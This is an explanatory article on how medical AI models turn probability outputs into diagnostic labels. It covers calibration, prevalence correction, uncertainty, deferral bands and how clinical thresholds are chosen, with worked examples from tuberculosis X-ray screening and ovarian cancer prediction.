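# Probability outputs from medical AI and the thresholds that send cases to a clinician

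## What does a diagnostic model's probability mean, and how does it become a result?

A diagnostic AI model is a program that takes information about a patient, such as a chest X-ray, an ultrasound scan or a set of blood results, and estimates the probability that the patient has a particular disease. Older models are regression equations with a handful of inputs, while many newer ones are neural networks that work on the image directly. Both produce a probability between 0 and 100 percent, and someone still has to decide how to show it, which values to call positive, and when to hand the case to a clinician. Those choices affect how many people with the disease a clinic sends home and how many healthy people it tests or treats unnecessarily.

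A diagnostic model's probability describes a group, even when it is reported for one patient. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* that a person's estimated risk is the rate of disease among people with the same values of the model's inputs. If a model uses only age and tumour size, "20 percent" means that 20 percent of people of that age with a tumour of that size have the disease. If the model also uses a blood test, the same patient belongs to a different group with a different risk, and both figures can be correct.

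### From an X-ray to a decision

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis*, ran a commercial program, JF CXR-1, on the X-rays of 93,319 patients from 39 health facilities in Yichang, China. The program first standardises each film: it adjusts the contrast, crops the image to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and centres the pixel values. A neural network then reduces the image to a raw score, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The sigmoid function squeezes this logit, z, into the range from 0 to 1:

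p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 becomes 50 percent, a logit of 2 becomes 88 percent and a logit of −2 becomes 12 percent. Models that choose among several diseases use a related function, the softmax, which raises e to the power of each disease's raw score and divides each result by their total, so the values add up to 100 percent. Both formulas produce numbers in the form of probabilities, but neither guarantees that those probabilities are accurate. *MedFormer-UR* (2026) notes that standard networks are often overconfident, particularly on ambiguous images or images unlike those in the training data.

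Next comes the threshold, or cut-off, the value at which the label changes. The manual for JF CXR-1 calls for further tuberculosis evaluation when the score exceeds 35 percent, so a film at 36 percent gets the label "suggestive of tuberculosis" and a film at 34 percent does not. In the workflow that Jiang and colleagues propose, a radiologist then reads the flagged films, 13,515 of the 93,319. (They applied the software to old images, so no patient's care depended on these scores.)

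The developer determines how the model produces a probability and usually recommends a threshold. The hospital or screening programme decides what happens after a positive label and can often change the threshold. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme in Manila where the software's developer recommended a threshold of 60 out of 100. The programme started at 25 and later raised the threshold to 28 and then 32, partly to stay within the laboratory's testing capacity. Clinical judgement and other evidence can still override the label. In Manila, people with symptoms of tuberculosis gave a sputum sample whatever their score.

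### How often the label is right

A threshold creates four possible outcomes. A patient with the disease gets a positive label (a true positive) or a negative one (a false negative), and a patient without it gets a negative label (a true negative) or a positive one (a false positive). Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the system labels positive. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it labels negative.

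Suppose both are 90 percent. The table shows such a system's results for 1,000 patients when 10 percent of them have the disease and when 1 percent do.

| Among 1,000 patients | Prevalence 10 percent | Prevalence 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 90 | 9 |
| False negatives | 10 | 1 |
| False positives | 90 | 99 |
| True negatives | 810 | 891 |
| Positive predictive value (share of positive results that are right) | 90 of 180, or 50% | 9 of 108, or 8.3% |
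| False discovery rate (share of positive results that are wrong) | 50% | 91.7% |
| Negative predictive value (share of negative results that are right) | 810 of 820, or 98.8% | 891 of 892, or 99.9% |
| False omission rate (share of negative results that are wrong) | 1.2% | 0.1% |

The system is the same in both columns. The second column has so many more healthy people that the tenth of them wrongly flagged far outnumber the nine true positives. The negative predictive value of 99.9 percent also makes the system look somewhat better than it is, since a program that labelled everyone negative would be right 99 percent of the time.

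Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* why predictive values are more useful than sensitivity and specificity when a clinician receives a result. Sensitivity and specificity are calculated from patients whose diagnosis is known, which the clinician doesn't have yet. Predictive values give the share of positive or negative results that are correct. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability of cancer in women with an ovarian tumour who are awaiting surgery. At a threshold of 10 percent, in 894 women of whom 434 had cancer, it gave 414 true positives, 164 false positives, 20 false negatives and 296 true negatives. Sensitivity was 95 percent and specificity only 64 percent, yet 72 percent of the positive results were right because almost half the women had cancer. In Yichang, by contrast,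 only 0.3 percent of patients had confirmed tuberculosis, so only 1.7 percent of the positive results matched a confirmed case, even though the specificity works out at roughly 86 percent.

Sensitivity and specificity can also change between settings. *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening* reports that software set to its maker's cut-off of 50 percent missed 58 of 116 tuberculosis cases among patients with advanced HIV disease in Maputo, Mozambique. Only 66 percent of the software's negative results were correct.

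### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its probabilities match outcomes. For example, about 20 in 100 patients given a probability of 20 percent should have the condition. Researchers check calibration by grouping patients by the model's probability and counting how many in each group have the condition. We can do a rough version of this check with the flagged patients in Yichang.

| Probability output | Patients | Confirmed tuberculosis | Observed share |
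|---|---|---|---|
| Above 35, up to 44 percent | 2,828 | 6 | 0.2% |
| Above 44, up to 56 percent | 2,995 | 11 | 0.4% |
| Above 56, up to 75 percent | 3,074 | 23 | 0.7% |
| Above 75 percent | 4,618 | 189 | 4.1% |

The observed shares are lower bounds, since many flagged patients never had a confirmatory test. That can hardly explain the gap. If the scores above 75 percent were calibrated, more than 3,460 of those 4,618 patients would have had tuberculosis, and the radiologists who originally read the films suspected it in 529. So the score is informative, with a rate in the highest-scoring group about twenty times that in the lowest, but it is not the probability of tuberculosis in this population. In Manila, similarly, 7 of the 473 people tested with scores of 28 to 31 had a positive test, or 1.5 percent. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* describes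 tuberculosis scores as correlating with the probability of disease, which is a weaker and safer claim. (Tuberculosis programmes also use "calibration" for the choice of a local threshold, which is a different activity.)

A change in how common the disease is can produce this kind of gap. Suppose half the films used to train a model show tuberculosis, and the model gives one film a probability of 75 percent, or odds of 3 to 1. Where only 0.3 percent of patients have the disease, the odds before anyone looks at a film are about 1 to 332 instead of 1 to 1. The evidence in the same film still triples the odds, but only to about 3 to 332, a probability of 0.9 percent.

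The order of the patients does not change in this example, so a model can rank patients well even when its probabilities are wrong. Ranking is usually measured by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. Van Calster and colleagues observe that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change its AUROC, but no woman would then reach the threshold for advanced surgery. The real ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 in their data, but the number of cancers was 23 percent higher than the sum of its probabilities.

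Such errors change who gets treated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk with nearly equal AUROCs, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. At a 20 percent risk threshold, the well-calibrated QRISK2 selected 110 of every 1,000 men for intervention, while NICE Framingham, which overestimated risk, selected 206.

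Besides a change in prevalence, a model's probabilities can be wrong because clinics measure the inputs differently, or because the model is overfitted, meaning it has learned chance patterns in its training data and gives probabilities that are too extreme. Good calibration at one hospital is therefore weak evidence of good calibration at another. *Validation of 30-Day Pediatric Hospital Readmission Risk Prediction Models* tested three models at 47 other hospitals, and each was adequately calibrated at only three to nine of them. Developers can often correct the probabilities by fitting a new curve that maps the model's outputs to local outcomes, which normally leaves the ranking of cases unchanged. They have to check calibration first, though, and only 31 of the 69 studies reviewed in *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease* reported any measure of it.

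### What "confidence" can mean

In *Explore AI Diagnostic Performance*, a teaching tool for clinicians, Ravi, Youssef and colleagues label a single axis both "AI Confidence Score" and "probability of pneumonia". The two quantities can differ a great deal, though people often conflate them.

Suppose a calibrated model gives a woman a 15 percent probability of ovarian cancer. With a cut-off of 50 percent, her label is negative and has an 85 percent probability of being right. With a cut-off of 10 percent, her label is positive, but the probability that she has the cancer is still 15 percent. The positive label is fine if it means "worth the more extensive operation", but a screen that read "positive, 85 percent confidence" would be badly misleading. This could easily happen, because a standard definition of confidence, which Konuk, Welch and colleagues use in *A framework for assessing joint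 human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, is the highest probability that the model assigns to any class. For this woman, that is the 85 percent probability that she does not have the cancer, wherever the cut-off lies.

A model's probability is an estimate, and the estimate is itself uncertain. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical 54-year-old with a brain injury. A model called CRASH puts this patient's risk of death or severe disability within six months at 59 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 47.7 to 69.3 percent. The interval describes how much the estimate might have differed if the developers had trained the model on a different sample of patients. It can be very narrow even when the probability is 50 percent and the outcome is as likely as not, and it can be wide when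 the probability is 5 percent.

This sometimes changes the decision. In another of their examples, a man would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 5 percent or more. The fitted equation gives a risk of 5.1 percent, but averaging over the range of estimates that the training data support gives 4.7 percent, so the recommendation changes from biopsy to no biopsy.

### Uncertainty that more data can reduce

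Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more or better data could in principle reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation that remains even with the best possible model, as when two patients have identical inputs but only one has the disease. More training cases will not remove it, although a further test on the patient might, since that changes the inputs.

*JUCAL* (2026) illustrates the difference with several models trained for the same task. If every model gives a patient a probability of about 50 percent, the uncertainty is aleatoric, as when several doctors each find the case too unclear to call. If half the models give nearly 0 percent and the other half nearly 100, the uncertainty is epistemic. The average is about 50 percent in both cases, so a clinician who sees only the average cannot tell which kind of uncertainty it reflects. In *Toward trustworthy healthcare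 AI*, Hekler and Buettner (2026) criticize most clinical AI systems for merging the two into one confidence score even though they call for different responses. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge and is a reason to collect more data, ask an expert or withhold an automatic result, whereas aleatoric uncertainty is a risk that doctor and patient have to manage.

Models trained on more data can still give the same patient very different risk estimates. Barreñada and colleagues built 59,400 models of ovarian cancer risk, using 100 training samples for each of 594 variations in method, measurement and source hospital, and applied them all to the same 100 patients. They then repeated this with larger samples of synthetic patients generated from real records. With the method and hospital fixed, increasing the training sample from 400 to 10,000 patients shrank the range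 containing the middle 95 percent of a patient's estimates from an average of 22 percentage points to 4. When the methods and hospitals varied as well, the average range at 10,000 was still 39 points. An average of 11 percent of those models disagreed with the majority about which side of the 10 percent risk threshold a patient fell on, compared with 12 percent with 400 training patients. Average AUROCs stayed at 0.92 to 0.93 throughout.

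This result makes it harder to rely on the exact value of a single probability. Most of the uncertainty is epistemic, so better knowledge could reduce it, but a larger sample of the same kind hardly does. Users normally see only one model's output, so this uncertainty is hidden from them. According to Barreñada and colleagues, decisions based on such models can still do more good than harm across a population, even when equally good models disagree about a particular patient.

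### One cut-off or two

A single threshold divides all probability outputs into positive and negative. Lowering it finds more of the disease but produces more false alarms. Products calculate their scores differently, so a threshold applies to only one product and one use. *Detection of other pathologies when utilising computer-assisted digital solutions for TB screening* lists the makers' recommended thresholds as 15 out of 100 for Lunit's INSIGHT CXR and 0.5 out of 1 for Qure.ai's qXR. The Stop TB Partnership, an international tuberculosis body, warns that a score of 30 from one product does not mean the same likelihood of disease as a 30 from another. The label also doesn't show how far a score is from the threshold. In Yichang, 36 percent and 99 percent are both labelled "suggestive of tuberculosis".

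A three-band scheme has two cut-offs. Cases below the lower one are clear negatives, cases above the upper one are clear positives, and those between them fall in the review band, where the system gives no definite result and passes the case to a clinician, which is called deferral. Coverage is the share of all cases that get a definite result. If 700 of 1,000 patients fall below the lower cut-off and 100 above the upper one, coverage is 80 percent and clinicians receive 200 cases. The false omission rate is the share of the 700 clear negatives that are wrong, and the false discovery rate is the share of the 100 clear positives that are wrong. A report can have three labels without using such a scheme. The software in Maputo has a middle category for films that are abnormal but do not suggest tuberculosis, and this category is a finding, not a deferral.

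*Before the Clinic* (2025) recommends that clinicians help choose the threshold at which a system defers to a doctor, and Konuk and colleagues suggest adjusting it to the number of doctors available. Doctors can also misdiagnose the deferred patients, so Konuk and colleagues count the software's and the doctors' errors together when they judge whether a scheme works.

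## Why is a score of 50.1 percent a problem?

Suppose a well-calibrated model gives one patient a 49.9 percent probability of disease and another 50.1 percent. With a cut-off of 50 percent, the first patient's result is "negative" and the second's is "positive". Among 1,000 patients like the first, 499 have the disease, compared with 501 among 1,000 like the second. A researcher would have to follow up about half a million patients at each score to distinguish that difference from chance. The two patients' logits are −0.004 and 0.004. A patient at 99 percent has a logit of 4.6 but gets the same "positive" result as the patient at 50.1 percent.

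Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, use the ovarian cancer model ADNEX to show what such labels hide. With a cut-off of 31 percent, 9 percent of the women labelled "low-risk" in their data had cancer. A woman with a probability of 30 percent gets the same label, and a doctor who sees only the label cannot tell that her risk is much higher than is typical for the group. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guideline for cancer researchers, warns that dividing any continuous measurement into categories loses information, and that using only two categories loses the most. Wynants and colleagues do accept that risk groups help in emergency medicine, where there is little time to deliberate.

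The same problem occurs at any other cut-off. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Breast Microcalcification on Mammography* describes a commercial program that gives suspicious calcium deposits a malignancy score and reports anything below 10 percent as negative. If the scores were calibrated, 9.9 and 10.1 percent would mean 99 and 101 cancers per 1,000 patients. The program kept the lower scores in its database, and the investigators raised the radiologists' level of suspicion by one step whenever the score exceeded 2 percent, so a deposit scoring 5 percent raised suspicion in the study even though the program reported it as negative.

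### Where the 50 percent comes from

Fifty percent is often just the software's default threshold. A classifier usually picks the class with the highest probability, a rule called argmax. With two classes, that is the one above 50 percent. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, looked at 53 research works that used the same public medical image datasets as they did. About three quarters reported no decision rule, which Godau and colleagues take to mean argmax.

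Researchers sometimes choose 50 percent because they have no other guidance. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Software in Intraoral, Panoramic, and CBCT Imaging* (Czyż, Różyło-Kalinowska and colleagues, 2026) compared a dental program called Diagnocat with one expert on 45 examinations. The program gives a probability for each condition but does not label it present or absent. The researchers asked the manufacturer for a threshold, but it recommended none, so they decided in advance to count any condition above 50 percent as present because it was then "more likely than not". They applied this threshold to every condition, from tooth decay to fractures.

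Fixing the rule beforehand kept the researchers from choosing the cut-off that made the program look best in a small sample. But their results, such as a sensitivity of 79 percent and a specificity of 59 percent on X-rays taken inside the mouth, describe the program combined with that rule. They recorded only the labels, so they could not check how the results would change with a cut-off of 30 or 70 percent.

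"More likely than not" is a reasonable standard for guessing whether a patient has a disease, but a poor one for deciding what to do, since doctors investigate many cancers that are probably not there. A threshold of 50 percent makes sense if a missed case and a false alarm do equal harm, correct results do no harm, and the model is calibrated. Wynants and colleagues consider equal harm rarely appropriate, and by weighing the harms they get a threshold of 6 percent for the ADNEX model. At 6 percent, the model found 98 percent of the cancers in their data, with a specificity of 61 percent. At 50 percent, it found 76 percent, with a specificity of 90 percent. The model made the fewest errors at a threshold of 31 percent. A calibrated model should make the fewest errors near 50 percent, so ADNEX's probabilities were probably somewhat low in that sample, although chance can also shift the threshold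 with the fewest errors.

### When 50.1 percent means 5 percent

As in the tuberculosis example earlier, a score can also be too high for a clinic where the disease is rarer than in the training data. Suppose half the training cases were again diseased, and 5 percent of the clinic's patients have the disease. The clinic can correct the score with odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

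corrected odds = model's odds × (odds of disease in the clinic ÷ odds of disease in the training data)

A score of 50.1 percent gives odds of 0.501 / 0.499, or 1.004. The odds in the training data were 1, and in the clinic they are 5 / 95, or 0.0526. Multiplying 1.004 by 0.0526 gives corrected odds of 0.0528, which is a probability of 5.0 percent.

When half the cases used to train a model are diseased, a score near 50 percent means that such an image is about equally common in people with and without the disease. The score is almost no evidence either way, so the patient's probability of disease stays about where it was before the image was taken. *Likelihood ratios* (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009) explains the same calculation for ordinary tests, where doctors multiply the odds before the test by a likelihood ratio. For a score of 50.1 percent, the ratio is 1.004. In a clinic where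 5 percent of patients have the disease, the model's score would have to be 95 percent for a patient to have an even chance of disease.

Developers often create this mismatch on purpose. Many diseases are rare, so developers drop healthy patients from the training data, duplicate ill ones or generate artificial ones until the two groups are equal. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tried all three methods on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. None improved the ranking of patients (the AUROC fell by 0.002 to 0.01), and all three made the probabilities less accurate. A developer who wants to catch more cases can usually just lower the cut-off of a model trained on the original data.

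The odds correction assumes that ill patients in the clinic resemble ill patients in the training data, that healthy patients in the clinic resemble healthy patients in the training data, and that only the proportions of the two groups differ. The assumption fails if the training cases came from a hospital that sees advanced disease and the clinic sees early disease, or if the clinic uses a different kind of scanner. The correction also requires the model to have been calibrated for the proportions in its training data.

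Where the assumption holds, the correction works well. Godau and colleagues trained networks for 30 medical image tasks and tested them on data with increasingly unequal classes, up to 10 to 1. Calibration worsened as the imbalance grew. A correction that used the expected prevalences kept the calibration error close to zero, and in the two-class tasks it cut wrong decisions by a quarter on average. Temperature scaling, a popular method, was not enough. It divides every logit by the same number, so a score of 50 percent, which has a logit of zero, stays at 50 percent. The clinic in the example instead needs to subtract 2.94 from every logit.

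### The same patient can get another score

Even a model with the right prevalence would probably give this patient a different number if its developer rebuilt it from a new sample of patients. In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2023) simulated a population and used one method to develop 1,000 models, each from a new random sample. They applied all the models to the same people. With 100 patients in each sample, a person whose true risk was about 50 percent got estimates from 14 to 85 percent. With 5,000 patients, the estimates for such a person still varied by about 10 percentage points in either direction.

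Real records show the same pattern. In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) modelled the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack and refitted the model 500 times on resampled data. When they used all 40,830 patients, the refitted models gave a person with an original estimate of 20 percent a risk between 15 and 25 percent. With only 500 patients, the range was from about 0 to 80 percent.

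Riley and Collins also calculated how often a refitted model would put a patient on the other side of a 10 percent threshold, which they call the classification instability index. In the small sample, the index was 15 to 20 percent for some patients with an estimated risk of 20 percent. In the full sample, it was small except for patients very close to the threshold. More data therefore makes fewer labels arbitrary, but the label of a patient at 50.1 percent with a cut-off of 50 percent will be among the last to become stable.

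Retraining a neural network on the same data can change a patient's score, because the network starts from random values and processes its training cases in random order. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, retrained a network 100 times on the same 5,000 simulated patients, changing only the random numbers. For people with a true risk between 50 and 60 percent, the middle 95 percent of a person's estimates spanned 9.5 percentage points on average. With a cut-off of about 53 percent, two retrained networks gave such a person opposite labels 11 percent of the time. For people with a true risk between 60 and 70 percent, this happened 0.1 percent of the time. Logistic regression fitted with a method that involves no randomness gave identical estimates every time.

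The choice of method matters too, as it did for the ovarian cancer models of Barreñada and colleagues. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) fitted five kinds of model to data from 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in a deep vein. A common threshold for this condition is 2 percent. Three of the models had the same AUROC, 0.84, but they gave one patient probabilities of 2.8, 1.2 and 1.1 percent, so only the first would have put the patient above the threshold. Part of the disagreement is a calibration problem, since the model that gave 2.8 percent put every patient in the dataset above 2 percent. Another patient got 36 percent from one model and 3 percent from another, but this larger gap would not have changed the label because both scores are above the threshold.

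Instability is often harmless when the estimate is far from the threshold. In *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period*, a child with an estimated risk of 20 percent had a range of 10 to 30 percent. The threshold was 8 percent, so the child was "high-risk" across that whole range.

In a hospital, a software update can amount to a retrained model. The image can also change, because a second X-ray taken a minute later differs slightly in position and exposure, and another scanner may give different contrast. The label changes for a patient at 50.1 percent if the logit falls by just over 0.004, while for a patient at 90 percent it would have to fall by 2.2.

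### "0.2 percent confident"

One way to warn the reader is to show how far a probability is from 50 percent. The margin score is the absolute difference between the probability of disease, p, and the probability of no disease, 1 − p, which equals |2p − 1|. The score rises from 0 when p is 50 percent to 100 percent when the model gives either outcome a probability of 100 percent.

| Probability of disease | Margin score | Label with a 50 percent cut-off | Label with a 10 percent cut-off |
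|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 80.2% | Negative | Negative |
| 10.1% | 79.8% | Negative | Positive |
| 49.9% | 0.2% | Negative | Positive |
| 50.1% | 0.2% | Positive | Positive |
| 90% | 80% | Positive | Positive |

Researchers have tried displays like "positive, 0.2 percent confident" on clinicians in a reader study. The score does show that 49.9 and 50.1 percent are nearly the same, but it is easy to misunderstand. A clinician could think the patient has a 0.2 percent chance of disease and send home someone whose chance is even. Or the clinician could think the label has a 0.2 percent chance of being right, when the actual chance is 50.1 percent.

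The margin is also measured from 50 percent, wherever the cut-off is. With a cut-off of 10 percent, a patient at 10.1 percent is borderline but has a margin of almost 80 percent, while a patient at 50.1 percent is far above the cut-off but has a margin of only 0.2 percent. If correcting for prevalence lowers a score from 50.1 to 5 percent, the margin rises from 0.2 to 90 percent, although the image is the same.

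### A third answer, and two new borderlines

Krstajic, Buturovic and colleagues (2017), in *Binary classification models with "Uncertain" predictions*, proposed giving two-class models a third answer, "Uncertain". They had trained the same model twice on the same data and found that some test samples changed category, all of them with probabilities close to 50 percent. They wanted to label these samples "Uncertain" and send them for more tests. The label covers both what they called "50:50" cases, where the evidence is balanced, and "don't know" cases, which are unlike anything in the training data.

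The idea was tested on chemical compounds, not patients. The table gives the results for a model that predicts which of 4,335 compounds cause mutations.

| Probabilities called "Uncertain" | Share called "Uncertain" | Errors among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 19.2% |
| 45 to 55 percent | 11.5% | 15.9% |
| 40 to 60 percent | 23.0% | 13.2% |
| 30 to 70 percent | 45.9% | 9.2% |

Errors fall steadily as the band widens, with no obvious place to stop. But when the cut-off was set at 30 or 70 percent, with the band around it, sensitivity and specificity never both improved. This matters for medicine, where cut-offs are often well below 50 percent. Still, if disease becomes more common as the score rises, removing the cases nearest the cut-off makes both the remaining positives and the remaining negatives more likely to be right.

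The labels closest to 50 percent were also not always the ones that flipped. In one of the researchers' smaller datasets, the drug memantine had a probability of 70 percent and indoramin had 60. When they retrained the model, leaving out one compound at a time, memantine's estimates ranged from 42 to 75 percent and indoramin's only from 54 to 67.

A band from 40 to 60 percent also replaces one borderline with two. A patient at 39.9 percent is classed as negative and one at 40.1 goes to review, and there is a similar split at 60. Krstajic and colleagues concede that cases will still flip between "Negative" and "Uncertain" and between "Uncertain" and "Positive", but argue that a flip from "Negative" to "Positive" becomes very unlikely. That depends on how stable the model is. Predictions from Miller and Blume's network had a typical range of 9.5 points, so they would seldom cross a 20-point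 band, but the models that Riley and Collins built from 100 patients could give one person a probability anywhere from 14 to 85 percent.

A better reply is that some borderline is unavoidable, because a patient either has a biopsy or doesn't, and that it should be judged by how much the action changes there and whether the change is justified. For the man who would choose a prostate biopsy at a 5 percent risk, Riley and colleagues calculate how much better or worse off he would be with the biopsy than without it. At exactly 5 percent, the difference is zero. If his true risk is close to that, a small error that tips the decision does him little expected harm, even if the label changes abruptly. If the cutoff were 50 percent, the same small error could deny a biopsy to a man who would clearly want one.

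At each edge of a band, a tiny change in score should not make a large difference to a patient's care. If the lower edge is at 40 percent and everyone below it goes home, a tiny change decides whether a clinician ever sees a patient with a two in five chance of disease. If the edge is at 1 percent, the same change decides whether a clinician checks someone who is almost certainly healthy, and either choice may be reasonable. Crossing the upper edge makes a large difference if "clear positive" leads straight to treatment, but a small one if a clinician confirms every positive first, because it then mostly affects how soon the patient is seen.

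## Where should a single threshold lie, and who should choose it?

A threshold should lie where acting and not acting are equally good for the patient. Let H be the harm of acting on a healthy patient, such as the pain and infection risk of an unnecessary biopsy, and let B be the benefit of acting on a sick one. For a patient whose probability of disease is p, acting has an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. The benefit is larger when

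p > H / (H + B)

If missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, H is 1, B is 9 and the threshold is 10 percent. Acting on 100 patients who each have a 10 percent probability of disease gives 10 sick patients nine units of benefit each and 90 healthy patients one unit of harm each, so the benefits and harms cancel.

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published this reasoning in the 1970s. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), they added a third option, further testing, which gives two thresholds instead of one.

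B is the harm that acting prevents, which is usually less than the disease's total harm. Wynants and colleagues assume that 95 percent of women with a missed ovarian cancer die or become severely ill, compared with 15 percent of women whose cancer is found, so B is 80. They set H at 5 to account for complications of unnecessary surgery. The threshold is therefore 5 / 85, the 6 percent mentioned earlier.

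A better treatment increases B and lowers the threshold. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that causes 1 percent of the people who take it to have a side effect as bad as a heart attack. If the drug prevents one heart attack in ten, it is worth taking only when a person's risk of a heart attack is above 10 percent. If it prevents one in five, the threshold falls to 5 percent. The formula gives a probability, so a clinic can apply it directly only to calibrated scores, and the tuberculosis scores in Yichang were not calibrated.

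Putting numbers on H and B is harder, because it means measuring pain, anxiety, money and early death on one scale. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) think this is the main reason few doctors use the method. They reverse the calculation by starting with the patient's probability, p, and calculating (1 − p) / p, which is how many times worse under-treatment must be than over-treatment before treatment is justified.

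Nixon and colleagues give the example of a healthy 40-year-old woman who has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms. She has about a 6 percent chance of developing a symptomatic infection, so treating her is justified only if failing to prevent an infection is at least about 16 times as bad as giving unnecessary antibiotics. They doubt that it is, and they recommend waiting. A doctor can often judge whether one harm is 16 times as bad as another without having an exact figure for either.

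The same calculation can be applied to a threshold already in use. If the model is calibrated, a threshold of 20 percent implies that a missed case is 4 times as bad as a false alarm, and a threshold of 2 percent implies that it is 49 times as bad.

### Comparing two thresholds

Net benefit is a way to compare thresholds by their results. It counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives, after converting them at an exchange rate:

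net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the threshold that the harms justify. The last term, t / (1 − t), equals H / B. At a threshold of 6 percent, one false positive cancels about a sixteenth of a true positive.

The table applies this to the ADNEX results from Wynants and colleagues, scaled to 1,000 women, of whom 410 have cancer. The last two columns give the net benefit per 1,000 women under two views of how bad a missed cancer is.

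| Who has advanced surgery | Cancers found | Unnecessary operations | Net benefit if a missed cancer is 16 times as bad | Net benefit if both errors are equally bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every woman | 410 | 590 | 373 | −180 |
| Women at 6 percent or more | 402 | 230 | 388 | 172 |
| Women at 50 percent or more | 312 | 59 | 308 | 253 |
| No one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A net benefit of 388 is as good as finding 388 cancers with no unnecessary operations. If a missed cancer is 16 times as bad as an unnecessary operation, the 6 percent threshold is best, and using the model at 50 percent is worse than operating on everyone. If the two errors are equally bad, a 50 percent threshold is better than a 6 percent one. Both columns use the same model and the same women, so accuracy figures alone are not enough to choose between the thresholds.

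Vickers and Elkin introduced a graph of this measure in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of values of t, where t is the cut-off and also sets the exchange rate. The curve for ADNEX would pass through 388 per 1,000 at 6 percent and 253 per 1,000 at 50 percent. The graph also has lines for acting on everyone and on no one. The reader decides which thresholds are reasonable for the decision and checks which line is highest there.

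Vickers and colleagues describe a hypothetical study in which a model predicts aggressive prostate cancer in men with a raised blood marker. Using the model is better than giving every man a biopsy unless the threshold is below 2 or 3 percent. At a threshold of 10 percent, using it is as good as avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing any aggressive cancer.

A decision curve does not show which threshold to choose. Picking the threshold where the curve is highest would be a mistake, because its heights at 6 percent and 50 percent depend on different exchange rates. In *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016) describe the exchange rate as a clinical judgement, which someone has to make before the curve is useful.

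### Other rules for choosing a threshold

Researchers and developers often choose thresholds without estimating the harms. Using a 50 percent cut-off amounts to assuming that a false positive and a false negative are equally harmful. Another common choice is the cut-off with the highest Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, points out that this choice also implies a ratio of harms, which changes with the prevalence of the disease.

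Suppose 10 of 1,000 people are ill. One missed case lowers sensitivity by 10 percentage points, and 99 false alarms lower specificity by the same amount, so the rule treats a missed case as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If 500 are ill, it treats the two errors as equally bad. But we have no reason to think that missing a case does less harm when the disease is more common.

Among the ADNEX thresholds that Wynants and colleagues list, 20 and 31 percent have the highest Youden index, 0.73, compared with 0.59 for 6 percent. But if a missed cancer is 16 times as bad as an unnecessary operation, the 20 percent threshold has a net benefit of 374 per 1,000 women, about as good as operating on everyone, and the 31 percent threshold has a net benefit of 355, which is worse. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* explains how to use the index, but also says that deciding which error is more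 important is a clinical matter.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine studies of how accurately AI detects breast cancer and found several rules in use for setting the threshold.

| How the study set its threshold | Studies | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the specificity of human readers | 3 | 59 to 67% | 97 to 98% |
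| Maximised the Youden index on its own test data | 2 | 72 to 73% | 88 to 93% |
| Used the vendor's or the model's own cut-off | 4 | 67 to 93% | 76 to 93% |

The pooled sensitivity was 73 percent and the pooled specificity 92 percent, but Ciurescu and colleagues warn that these figures average the answers to nine different questions. Studies with higher sensitivity tended to have lower specificity. Different thresholds would produce that pattern even if all the programs were equally good, so the table is poor evidence about which program is best.

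Matching human readers means choosing the cut-off at which the software wrongly flags the same share of healthy women as a radiologist does. This is a sensible way to compare their sensitivity, because both then have the same false-positive rate. Using that cut-off in practice, however, keeps the radiologists' balance between missed cases and false alarms, whether or not that balance was right.

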